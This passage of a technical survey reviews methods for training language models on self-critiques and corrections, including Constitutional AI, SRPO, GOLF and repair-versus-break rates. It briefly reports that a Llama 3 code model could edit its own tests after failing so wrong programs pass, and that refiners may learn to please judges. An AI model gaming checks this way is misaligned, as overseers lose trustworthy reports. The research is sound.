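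Some methods have no judge and treat every correction as an improvement. The best known is the supervised stage of Constitutional AI.

### Constitutional AI's supervised stage

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their refiner was an assistant trained on human ratings to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm.

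1. The assistant receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. It writes a draft. In this example, the draft recommends an (invented) app called VeryEasyHack.
3. A written instruction asks the assistant to criticize the draft according to a principle. It replies that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
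4. A second instruction asks for a rewritten answer without the harmful content. The correction advises against hacking.
5. The correction takes the draft's place, and steps 3 and 4 repeat with another principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. Each prompt gets four corrections in all.
6. SFT trains a pretrained model to give the corrections from all four rounds in response to the original prompt.

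People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335, so the four rounds produced about 731,000 targets. To preserve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues added the assistant's ordinary answers to about 135,000 requests for help, two for each request. The policy in step 6 had not been trained as an assistant before, so it had to learn from these targets how to hold a conversation and avoid harm.

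Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of models and chose the better answer at each turn. They found the new policy more harmless than the assistant that had written its targets, but less helpful. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings of both qualities, did better than the policy on both. The corrections may not be the only reason the policy was less helpful, because it learned purely by imitation while the other two models had gone through reinforcement learning.

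Bai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in individual corrections. They had a model trained on human preferences rate the answers after each round of correction. Harmlessness scores rose every time, and helpfulness scores fell. They caution that such ratings are less reliable when scores are high. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the first correction had almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. Using more principles made the corrections more varied but no more harmless.

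Bai and colleagues also tried skipping step 3 and asking for a rewritten answer straight away. With small models, corrections scored higher for harmlessness when they followed a critique, but with large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its corrections were usually less harmful than the drafts. This is probably because the instruction in step 4 already specifies what to remove, whereas the refiner in the maths experiments of Madaan and colleagues had to find the error itself. Bai and colleagues still kept the critiques because they make the refiner's reasoning easier to inspect.

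Anthropic used the resulting policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a model chose the less harmful of two answers. This made the policy considerably less harmful, but versions overtrained on these choices could be overly harsh or add stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

### Smaller models and other principles

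In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. After some training in following instructions, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers to Anthropic's harmful prompts, and Zhang used SFT to train it on about 10,000 corrections. The resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and Zhang used DPO to train the model on about 5,000 of these pairs.

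On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, the score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. It dropped by 0.2 points in the first turn and 1.0 in the second. Zhang tested only the final model, so the separate effects of the corrections and DPO are unknown.

The final model also developed a fault that Zhang describes as model collapse. It ended some answers by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day, with a smiley each time. Zhang traced this to the corrections, many of which contained repeated emojis that the refiner had added along with the fix and no filter had removed. The repeated text stays in the conversation, which may explain part of the loss in the second turn.

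Zhang concludes that small models struggle to improve themselves, since Bai and colleagues' model had no such problem. Zhang tested only one model of one size, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The replication also used far fewer corrections than the original and a different second stage, and Zhang did not try training on corrections with the emojis removed. Larger models produce similar clutter. Meta's developers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that their training data, which was mostly written by models, contained too many emojis and exclamation points. They used this data for models of up to 405 billion parameters. They wrote rules to remove or change such examples and limited the share of answers with phrases like "I apologize". Cleaning the corrections may therefore matter as much as the size of the refiner.

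The content of the principles also matters, even if their number doesn't. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) applied critique, revision and DPO to Mistral-7B twice, using a different list of ten principles each time. They derived the first list only from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the second also from the reasons people gave for their choices and from survey answers about how AI should behave. On 100 harmful prompts, 37% of the first model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the second's.

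This difference hardly showed on standard tests. Both models scored 62% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and they were nearly equal on a test of social bias. The first list was more about style, probably because safety seldom comes up when people compare everyday answers. Only 2.5% of the annotators' reasons used words related to safety, compared with 10.7% of the survey answers. A refiner that follows a principle about clarity may just make a harmful answer clearer. The experiment is limited because the researchers labeled the answers themselves and used the principles to guide DPO as well as the corrections.

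### Feedback on the draft and comparison with it

A person can comment on what is wrong with a particular draft, whereas a principle applies to every draft. Scheurer and colleagues scaled up their earlier work with such comments in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They first tested whether models could follow a comment at all, with the simple task of removing words from a text. Only models with 175 billion parameters did so accurately. Much smaller models have since made good use of critiques, including Song and colleagues' policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

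Scheurer and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to summarize texts. Fine-tuning on model-written refinements worked better than on human summaries, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. They suggest this was because the model could match the distribution of refinements more closely. This agrees with the later ReDraft experiments, in which corrections were much more predictable to the policies than expert answers were. When Scheurer and colleagues combined refinements with good-or-bad judgments, the summaries reached roughly human quality.

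D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paired each draft with a revision of it and always labeled the revision as the better answer. Most preference pairs need a judge to choose between the two answers. The automatic label is wrong whenever the edit makes the answer worse, so the procedure works best when the model revising the drafts is much stronger than the model being trained.

SRPO, which trains the policy and the refiner together, avoids this assumption by learning from human choices. Choi and colleagues tested it by training LLaMA-7B on 93,000 preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The model wrote a summary and revised it up to five times, and GPT-4 compared each version with a human-written summary. On XSum, a collection of news articles not used in training, the fifth revision won 90% of the comparisons, 15% ahead of DPO. On new Reddit posts, the fourth revision did best and the methods'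 results were closer.

These figures are for revised answers, so they measure the trained refiner as well as the policy. Revision did not improve the results for DPO and IPO, but neither method had trained the model to revise. Using GPT-4 as the judge adds some doubt, because XSum's human summaries are single sentences and GPT-4 might prefer a longer summary because it covers more.

First drafts give a better idea of what the policy itself learned than revised answers do. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Choi and colleagues found that SRPO led DPO and IPO by 4% without revision. One revision increased the lead to 6%, and the revised answers won 56% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The modest lead on first drafts suggests that the policy learned something from training alongside a refiner.

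### Merging several criticized drafts

In all these methods, the refiner works on one draft at a time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, give the refiner all the failed drafts for a prompt, each with a critique. The refiner can then combine, for example, a good structure from one draft with a good example from another.

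The GOLF method extends GRPO. The policy writes a group of drafts, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges each one against an answer by GPT-4o, gives a reward of 1 if the draft is better and 0 if not, and writes a critique. The policy then reads the failed drafts with their critiques and writes a group of corrections, which the same judge scores. If every draft failed, GOLF replaces one of them at random with a successful correction. In a group of eight, the correction then scores +0.875 and each remaining draft −0.125, whereas plain GRPO would give every draft a score of zero.

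Song and colleagues dropped the importance weights for off-policy corrections like this one. Huang and colleagues keep a weight for each token but reshape it. Let $u$ be the token's probability given the prompt alone, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the correction. The training objective uses

$$f(u)=\frac{u}{u+0.1}$$

in place of $u$. Differentiating shows how strongly each token's log probability gets pushed, apart from the correction's score:

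$$\frac{0.1\,u}{(u+0.1)^2}$$

The push is 0.08 for a token that is equally probable with and without the feedback ($u=1$). It peaks at 0.25 for a token that is ten times as probable with the feedback, and falls back to 0.08 at a hundred times. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the feedback made considerably more probable, and gives little weight to tokens that the policy would almost never write by itself.

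Huang and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 prompts from real conversations. The table gives the average of six scores from five tests of conversation, instruction following and creative writing, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| GRPO, reward from comparisons | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| GRPO, reward from a rubric | 40.11 | 67.08 |
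| Corrections from one draft and critique | 40.92 | 66.96 |
| Corrections from merged drafts (GOLF) | 50.19 | 69.26 |

The Qwen result is more trustworthy than the Llama result. Llama's average includes a score of 69.67 on a length-adjusted version of one test, although the same model scored 53.42 without the adjustment. The adjusted score is hard to reconcile with the lead of only 12.7% over GRPO that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for this test. Without that score, GOLF's lead over the best alternative for Llama shrinks from 9.3 to 5.4 points. In creative writing, the Llama model did better with rubric rewards than with GOLF.

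The improvement over using one draft and critique suggests that merging helps, and further tests support this. Removing the other drafts from the refiner's prompt lowered performance on these open-ended tasks by 12.2%, and removing the critiques lowered it by 18.9%. A version that added a correction to every group did markedly worse than one that added corrections only when all or nearly all the drafts had failed.

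Reinforcement learning with the corrections also outperformed SFT on the same corrections, by an average of 37%. Song and colleagues found the same ranking on checkable tasks. SFT trains the policy to imitate every correction, even on prompts the policy could already answer well.

Using separate judges for training and testing partly guards against a policy that only learns one judge's quirks. But GPT-4o and Qwen3 may share preferences, such as for length or a confident tone, so human readers would be a better test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports such a test for a method that learns from a judge's comparisons instead of corrections. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time, and the trained model had a 73.9% win rate on a fiction benchmark. Training on a judge's preferences can therefore produce writing that people like, at least where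 judging is easier than writing.

GOLF, which uses written corrections, and SDPO, which uses token scores, performed almost equally well on programming problems. With the same problems and feedback from running the code, GOLF solved 47.7%, SDPO 47.5% and GRPO 44.1%. This is the closest thing yet to a fair comparison of written corrections and token scores. However, GOLF also used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone would have done as well.

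Token scores can also work without a judge on open-ended questions. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Scale AI gave the self-teacher a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The self-teacher scored one draft per prompt. On medical and scientific questions, the trained policies met the criteria about as well as policies trained by GRPO with a judge. With a stronger judge, GRPO could still outperform self-distillation.

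The rubric helped the self-teacher more than a sample answer that the model had written. Such an answer is in the policy's own style but may contain little information that the policy lacks. A rubric adds information about the question without supplying wording to copy. The rubric still has to be good, because removing the judge doesn't fix wrong or missing criteria.

### What developers say they use

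Meta and Cohere both describe having people edit answers. For Llama 3, annotators compared answers from two models and could then improve the better one by editing it or by giving the model feedback and letting it try again. Some prompts therefore had three answers, with the edited one ranked first. Meta used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts human preferences, and then used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 new answers for SFT. A human edit could influence Llama 3 this way without being a training target itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the process seems designed to produce clear differences in quality, not small edits.

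Cohere used human edits more directly to train its 111-billion-parameter model, according to *Command A* (2025). Annotators rated two answers to each prompt. If one was better but still short of the top rating, they improved it. Cohere used the improved versions as SFT targets, in preference pairs, and to train its reward model.

Meta had Llama 3 correct its own code to produce training data. The model solved generated programming problems, and automatic tools checked the syntax and ran tests. When a check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. This produced about a million training dialogues, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. Meta used only dialogues whose final solution passed every check for supervised fine-tuning. But the model also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure instead of fixing the solution, so a program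 could pass and still be wrong.

Meta added these checks because the largest Llama 3 model did not improve, and sometimes got worse, when trained on its own unchecked answers. The smaller models improved a lot when trained on answers from a larger one. Similarly, in the experiments on checkable tasks, corrections helped most when they contained information that the policy lacked. The developers of the strongest model have no better model to supply that information, so they need a test, a person or some other outside source.

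Many answers about code mix explanation with code fragments that can't be run. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score such answers, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both points. Benchmark performance then fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta's developers then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until those answers earned both points.

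Revising an answer until a judge accepts it gives the judge repeated chances to make a mistake. If the judge accepts one bad answer in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of five bad revisions 41% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, which may make things worse if the refiner learns to produce what the judge favors. Meta's two automatic measures of quality, the reward model and the Llama judge, often disagreed, so at least one of them must have been wrong fairly often. Meta reports that performance recovered after the revisions, possibly because the difficult prompts were back in the data rather than because the revised answers were especially good.

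Cohere also used SRPO. Cohere's developers compared it with DPO, IPO and another preference method for teaching the model to follow instructions, and found that SRPO did best across their tests, but they published no scores from the comparison. They used SRPO again near the end of training, on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, and averaged the log probabilities over each answer's tokens to limit the influence of length. Cohere invented SRPO, so its choice of the method is weaker evidence of the method's merits than adoption by a competitor would be.

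Two reports from 2026 describe corrections for narrower purposes. *Motif 3* (2026) covers a model that can work as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A preliminary version of the model identified decisions that tended to go wrong in failed runs. The developers generated similar situations and obtained corrected actions for them, given everything that had happened up to that point. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these corrections, complete runs and other data. Correcting one decision avoids rewriting a long run in which most steps may have been sound.

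The other report, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes rewriting in safety training. A model that was shown the safety policy wrote examples, and after filtering, a separate model rewrote them for SFT. The rewrites served a similar purpose to the revisions in Constitutional AI, though they weren't necessarily corrections of Beam's own drafts. They made up 1.6% of the SFT data for one of the teacher models behind Beam.

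### Why these reports seldom isolate the effect of corrections

Developers aim to release a good model, and corrections are usually a small part of a long training process. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures reflect the rewritten examples, the rest of the SFT data, a separate stage of reinforcement learning for safety, and the merging of several expert models. The rewritten examples make up 1.6% of one teacher's data, so their effect would be hard to detect in these figures.

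Cohere trained Command A in even more stages. It trained an initial model, split it into six experts, averaged their parameters, trained six new experts by reinforcement learning, and averaged those. It then alternated between SRPO and reinforcement learning until human ratings stopped improving. Averaging mixes a model that learned from corrections with others that didn't, and later stages can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one. Meta also repeated its main training process six times, collecting new data and adjusting the mixture each time.

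Compute is another obstacle, because measuring the effect of corrections properly would require repeating the later training stages without them. Testing the results also takes work. Cohere tracked 500 separate measures and found that evaluating merged models took far more effort than merging them. Developers therefore tend to run comparisons on smaller models or single stages and publish only their conclusions, as Cohere did with SRPO.

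Academic experiments can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhang and Bell and colleagues both tested their models only after DPO. Bai and colleagues tested their policy before reinforcement learning, which makes their older experiment more informative about corrections than many newer reports. But they didn't train a matching policy on the uncorrected drafts. Doing so with the same prompts, number of answers and training steps would separate the benefit of the corrections from the effect of learning to imitate an assistant.

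## Tests of how often refiners repair answers and how often they break them

Suppose a policy gets 80% of its drafts right, and a refiner repairs 20% of the wrong drafts and breaks 10% of the right ones. Out of every 100 drafts, the refiner repairs 4 and breaks 8, which leaves 76 right answers. If the policy trained on all 100 corrections, 24 of its targets would be wrong, compared with 20 if it trained on its own drafts.

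This is the earlier formula for revision without a verifier, $a(1-b)+(1-a)\,r$, where $a$ is the share of drafts that are right, $r$ is the repair rate and $b$ is the break rate.

### The accuracy at which revision stops helping

Revision raises accuracy when it repairs more answers than it breaks, so when $(1-a)\,r>ab$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a<\frac{r}{r+b}.$$

With the rates above, the threshold is 67%, so the refiner harms any policy more accurate than that. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, a break rate of 1% cancels a repair rate of 19%.

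Accuracy also approaches the threshold if the refiner keeps revising at the same rates. Each round multiplies the distance from the threshold by $1-r-b$, or 0.7 here, so accuracy goes from 80% to 76%, 73.2%, 71.2% and eventually 67%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites independent work by Liu and Meng that models repeated revision in this way. Constant rates are a simplification, because the refiner probably repairs the easiest errors first.

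*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of difficult questions, using two correction methods. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer its own checking questions, while RARR looks up evidence. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Method | Repair rate | Break rate | Accuracy above which revision hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
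| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84% |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91% |

Both refiners are good by the field's standards, but if they kept repairing and breaking answers at the same rates, either would lower the accuracy of a policy that was right 95% of the time.

### What a verifier changes and what it lets through

A perfect verifier can keep correct drafts from being revised, discard wrong answers after revision, or do both. The results for the opening example are as follows.

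| Use of the verifier | Prompts that supply a target | Targets that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Before revision | 100% | 84% |
| After revision | 76% | 100% |
| Both | 84% | 100% |

Keeping the correct drafts and revising nothing would supply targets for 80% of prompts, which is more than checking only after revision supplies. Checking both before and after revision raises this to 84%, and this small gain comes entirely from prompts that the policy got wrong.

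Real verifiers make mistakes, and even a low error rate can leave many wrong answers among the accepted corrections. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and a random 5% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts one of the 20 wrong drafts and passes 19 to the refiner, which repairs 3.8. The verifier then accepts 0.76 of the 15.2 that are still wrong, so one in six accepted corrections is wrong. If the refiner repaired only 1% of wrong drafts, about five in six accepted corrections would be wrong.

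A verifier that checks only the final answer also lets faulty reasoning through, as it did with the muddled clock correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can copy the answer from its instructions and adjust its reasoning to fit, so their repair rates can include right answers with unsound reasoning.

### Revision with and without feedback

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests revision on open-ended questions and grades the answers with checklists. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays from the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities, and mathematics problems. Each problem comes with about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer identified the main phenomenon in a passage. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. Models drafted most of the others from reference answers, and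 the researchers revised them. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of 854 checklist items appropriate.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In one condition, the model received no feedback and could stop at any point. In the other, it was told which items its answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

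| Model | First answer | Last answer, no feedback | Last answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without feedback, the scores hardly moved. The models may have changed their answers little, or they may have broken about as many as they repaired. Gemini's gain of 1.8 points fits a repair rate of 2.6% with no breaks, but also a repair rate of 6.7% with a break rate of 10%. The strict scoring hides partial improvements too, since an answer that goes from six of ten items to nine still fails.

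The scores with feedback are impressive but inflated, because the feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading. Lee and colleagues also overstate them slightly by saying that large open-weight models reach "near-perfect levels", since those with at least 70 billion parameters finished between 59% and 91%.

In a further test, two models were shown the whole checklist but not which items they had failed. Gemini reached 75.8% and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can fix problems but often can't identify them. That is probably right, though a checklist written from a reference answer also reveals some of what a good answer contains. When models were given only half of the failed items, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest. A refiner with specific feedback may therefore correct only what the feedback covers and leave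 every other error in place.

The newest models in this benchmark date from 2025, so today's best models may do better. Results have already changed since 2023, when *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported, according to Lee and colleagues, that models often failed to improve their reasoning without good outside feedback. By 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 could raise its own score on AIME 2024 by 13.4 points, or about four problems out of 30, but it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

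Small models have also improved their scores. In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to review and improve its answers on five mathematics tests, with no hint about whether they were right. Its average score rose from 56.0% to 64.1% without extra training. However, the score was *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, which barely detects breaks. If all four drafts are right and each has a 10% chance of breaking, the problem still counts as solved 99.99% of the time.

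The evidence on everyday requests is less encouraging. In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a range of models revise their answers to 256 prompts over several rounds. They tried three revision prompts, from detailed guidance to no instructions, and scored the answers with a reward model. They found "no clear evidence" that models could refine their own answers, and in some cases the average score fell. These averages show the net effect of revision but can't separate repairs from breaks.

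The same study also used AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with another model's. After ordinary SFT, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.9% with its first drafts and 13.8% after three revisions. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 17.0% to 9.2%. But on MATH, revision raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 18.2% to 29.5%. A model that starts at 18% has few right answers to break, so even a poor refiner can raise its accuracy.

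### How revision ability changes with model size

Zhang and colleagues made revision harder by removing the right answer from the refiner's instruction while still showing the refiner the expert's solution. The table gives the repair rates in percent.

| Model size | Clocks, answer stated | Clocks, answer withheld | Jigsaws, answer stated | Jigsaws, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 56.8 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 2.5 |
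| 7B | 65.0 | 17.2 | 94.0 | 18.8 |
| 32B | – | 99.5 | – | 96.8 |

The 3B model usually returned its original reading unchanged. On jigsaws, it would have done better by picking one of the other 23 orders at random, which succeeds about 4% of the time. Its high repair rates when the answer was stated therefore seem to come in large part from copying that answer.

Success levelled off above 32B parameters. On its first attempt, the 72B model read only 0.9% of clocks correctly and solved 13.5% of jigsaws, so the larger models had improved much more at using a reference solution than at the task itself. It is unclear whether they used the reasoning in the solution or just copied its answer, because the verifier would accept both. The experiment also doesn't measure break rates, since this method never revises a correct draft.

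Self-teachers seem to improve with size too. In Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments, SDPO's advantage over GRPO was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with larger ones. With the older Qwen2.5 models, SDPO did better than GRPO at 7B but worse at 1.5B. Mixing GRPO's reward-based scores into SDPO helped the 0.6B model considerably but slightly hurt the 8B model. This fits the explanation that small models misjudge where their drafts went wrong and need the reward to compensate.

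Larger models don't always score higher, however. When given feedback on RefineBench, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 89.5%, while Llama-3.1-405B reached 64.9%. A model's training may matter as much as its size.

### Training the refiner

Zeng and colleagues used each preference pair twice to train Llama-3.1-8B to revise answers. The model learned to write the preferred answer from the prompt alone, and from the prompt with the rejected answer included as a draft. They then did preference training on both tasks. Next, they had the model write and revise answers to new prompts, used a reward model to pick out better and worse versions, and continued training on those pairs.

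After two rounds, the model won 45.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with its first drafts and 62.3% after three revisions. By contrast, revision had made the ordinary SFT model's answers worse.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model to check the answers, in which the trained refiner's third revision always counted as better than the first draft. The win rate of first drafts still rose from 19.1% to 28.4% over two rounds, well below the 45.0% reached with the reward model. Unchecked corrections from a trained refiner can therefore improve a policy, but they introduce what Zeng and colleagues describe as significant noise.

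Revision helped less as the policy improved. On MATH, it raised accuracy by 12.7 points early in training, when 32.8% of first drafts were right, and by 1.4 points at the end, when 48.7% were. Having fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to break explains only part of this decline. If the repair and break rates had stayed constant, the break rate would have to be about 35%, which is implausibly high for a refiner that helped this much. The remaining errors were probably harder to repair.

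Jiao and colleagues' method, ThinkTwice, needs no preference pairs, only problems with known answers. Each pair of training steps works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO rewards the right ones.
2. The program picks one of those answers at random as a draft.
3. The policy writes a group of revisions, again with no hint about whether the draft was right, and GRPO rewards the right ones.

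The reward in step 3 trains the model both to repair wrong drafts and to preserve right ones, because the model earns it only when the revised answer is right. As the policy improves, more of the drafts are right, so revision training automatically shifts from fixing answers to leaving them unchanged.

On the training problems, ThinkTwice's break rate fell to almost zero in the second half of training. A policy trained only with GRPO had a break rate more than five times that of ThinkTwice's best version. ThinkTwice also had the higher repair rate throughout, which matters because a refiner could reach a break rate of zero by copying every draft. The table gives average pass@4 on the five mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

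| Training | First drafts | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| ThinkTwice | 65.6 | 71.9 |

Most of the benefit appears after revision. ThinkTwice leads DAPO by only one point on first drafts, which is modest evidence that learning to revise also improves a policy's first answers. The refiner also worked well on drafts by the other trained models, which suggests that it learned more than the habits of one policy.

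Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a model to find errors. They call it a verifier, but "critic" describes it better because it writes feedback for the policy as well as giving a verdict. A model can often find an error by comparing a draft with a reference solution even when it can't find the error alone. They therefore use a copy of the model that sees the reference solution as a teacher, and train the critic to give the same feedback without seeing it. The training also rewards correct verdicts.

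They tested the critic on about 150 *hard* mathematics problems, which Qwen3-8B solves less than 20% of the time, and about 150 *hardest* ones, which it never solved in 32 tries. The policy, also Qwen3-8B, revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. With the trained critic, it ended up solving 27.4% of the hard problems and 5.5% of the hardest. With an untrained critic, it solved 20.6% of the hard ones. Qwen3-32B, four times as large, solved 17.8% and 2.7% without a critic. Training the critic by SFT on the teacher's feedback didn't improve the results, and rewarding only its verdicts improved them little.

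Better verdicts explain only part of the improvement. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied true verdicts, feedback from the untrained critic added 5.2 points on hard problems over a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong, and feedback from the trained critic added another 3.2. Training also largely compensated for smaller size, since a trained 4B critic did almost as well as a trained 8B one, at 26.4%.

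The gains in science were larger, from 1.5% to 21.0% on the hardest problems, but they are harder to interpret. At least some of the questions are multiple-choice, including a four-option one that Hübotter and colleagues reproduce. A policy that always picks the same wrong option can score higher just from being told to pick another.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained a policy to revise with the critic's help, rewarding only the final answer. The policy had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, but this training raised its first-draft accuracy on hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%. Most of the gain across both sets of problems didn't require the trained critic. First-draft accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the policy criticized itself during training, and to 31.2% with the trained critic. A mediocre critic may therefore be good enough for training when the reward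 checks the final answer.

This result conflicts with Song and colleagues' finding that practice at revising seldom improves first drafts. The difference may be because Wu and Raghunathan's policy had already learned all it could from single attempts, but neither study tested this.

### Blind spots that the policy and the refiner share

To measure a repair rate, a developer has to know which answers are right. Counting how often the refiner changes a draft is not enough, because different repair rates can produce the same count. Suppose the refiner changes 10% of drafts. It could be repairing every error of a policy that is right 90% of the time, or repairing a fifth of the errors of a policy that is right half the time and breaking nothing.

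The second case is to be expected if the refiner is prone to the same mistakes as the policy. A model that misapplies a theorem when solving a problem will probably accept the same misuse when checking the solution.

A refiner's approval of its own revisions doesn't show that they are more accurate. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, the untrained critic gave rising scores over successive rounds of revision while accuracy stayed flat. The researchers could see the problem only because they had the right answers. When the trained and untrained critics accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of those accepted by the trained critic were right. The model could therefore learn to recognize some of the errors it had missed, but it learned this from reference solutions, an outside check.

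Sometimes a draft doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model that corrected its own speech transcripts from the text alone broke between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free ones, depending on the collection. With the audio, it broke between 1.0% and 2.6%. Without the audio, it once changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Both phrases are plausible, and the text doesn't show which one the speaker used. The percentages are rough because there were few error-free transcripts and some of the changes affected only spelling.

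A developer can catch some errors without outside information by asking the same question several times or in different words. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. But this test misses blind spots, which produce the same wrong answer every time. A refiner from another model family may have different blind spots, though models trained on similar data could share many of them. A developer can also plant known errors in drafts, but a refiner may find these more easily than the errors its own policy makes. None of these studies measured how often a policy and its refiner miss the same errors. On present evidence, any check that relies on those two models alone will miss errors that both make consistently.

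An outside check can be limited to a sample of drafts, but the sample has to be large when the policy is good. Suppose experts check 1,000 drafts and their corrections, the policy is right 95% of the time, and the refiner repairs 30% of errors and breaks 2% of right answers. On average they would find 15 repairs and 19 breaks, a difference so small that chance could easily reverse it. The experts can save much of the work by checking only the answers the refiner changed, because unchanged answers can't affect the difference.

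## Experiments that vary what the refiner is shown

A refiner can receive the draft, a verdict on it, an error message, a critique, a worked solution or a short hint. Several studies from 2026 kept the training method the same and changed only this context. Most of them used a self-teacher, so their results apply less directly to refiners that write corrections.

### Error messages, sample solutions and the draft

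Hübotter and colleagues tried four contexts in their coding experiment with Qwen3-8B, which solved 27.9% of the problems before training. The sample solutions were the policy's own successful drafts. To test the self-teacher before training, they had it write programs. They then trained a policy on the self-teacher's scores for 60 steps.

| Self-teacher's context | Self-teacher's accuracy (%) | Same test output as the draft (%) | Trained policy's accuracy (%) | Trained policy's entropy |
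|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5 | 13.7 | 39.9 | 0.40 |
| Sample solution | 42.4 | 12.1 | 42.6 | 0.41 |
| Error messages and sample solution | 42.5 | 10.1 | 48.3 | 0.38 |
| Draft, error messages and sample solution | 39.3 | 30.0 | 44.5 | 0.23 |

Adding error messages to the sample solution barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy, but it raised the trained policy's accuracy by 5.7 points. This may be because the standard prompt includes error messages only when no draft in the group has solved the problem. The self-teacher probably still fails on most of those problems, but the policy can still learn from its scores. With neither a sample solution nor error messages in the prompt, the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

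Adding the draft lowered the trained policy's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5% and made its answers less varied (lower entropy). The self-teacher's program gave the same test output as the draft in 30.0% of cases, up from 10.1%. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that seeing the draft biases the self-teacher towards it, an effect known as *anchoring*.

Including the draft in the prompt matters because it shows the self-teacher which token comes next at each position, whereas it normally sees only the draft tokens so far. In the running example, the prompt would contain `return list(range(1, n))`. When scoring reaches `range(1, n`, copying from the prompt favors the closing bracket, which is the mistake that the feedback should count against.

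Anchoring may also affect revision without training. When Hübotter and colleagues had the model retry hard problems repeatedly, keeping only the past feedback in the prompt worked significantly better than keeping the past attempts as well as the feedback. Dropping the attempts also left room for more feedback, so anchoring may not be the whole cause.

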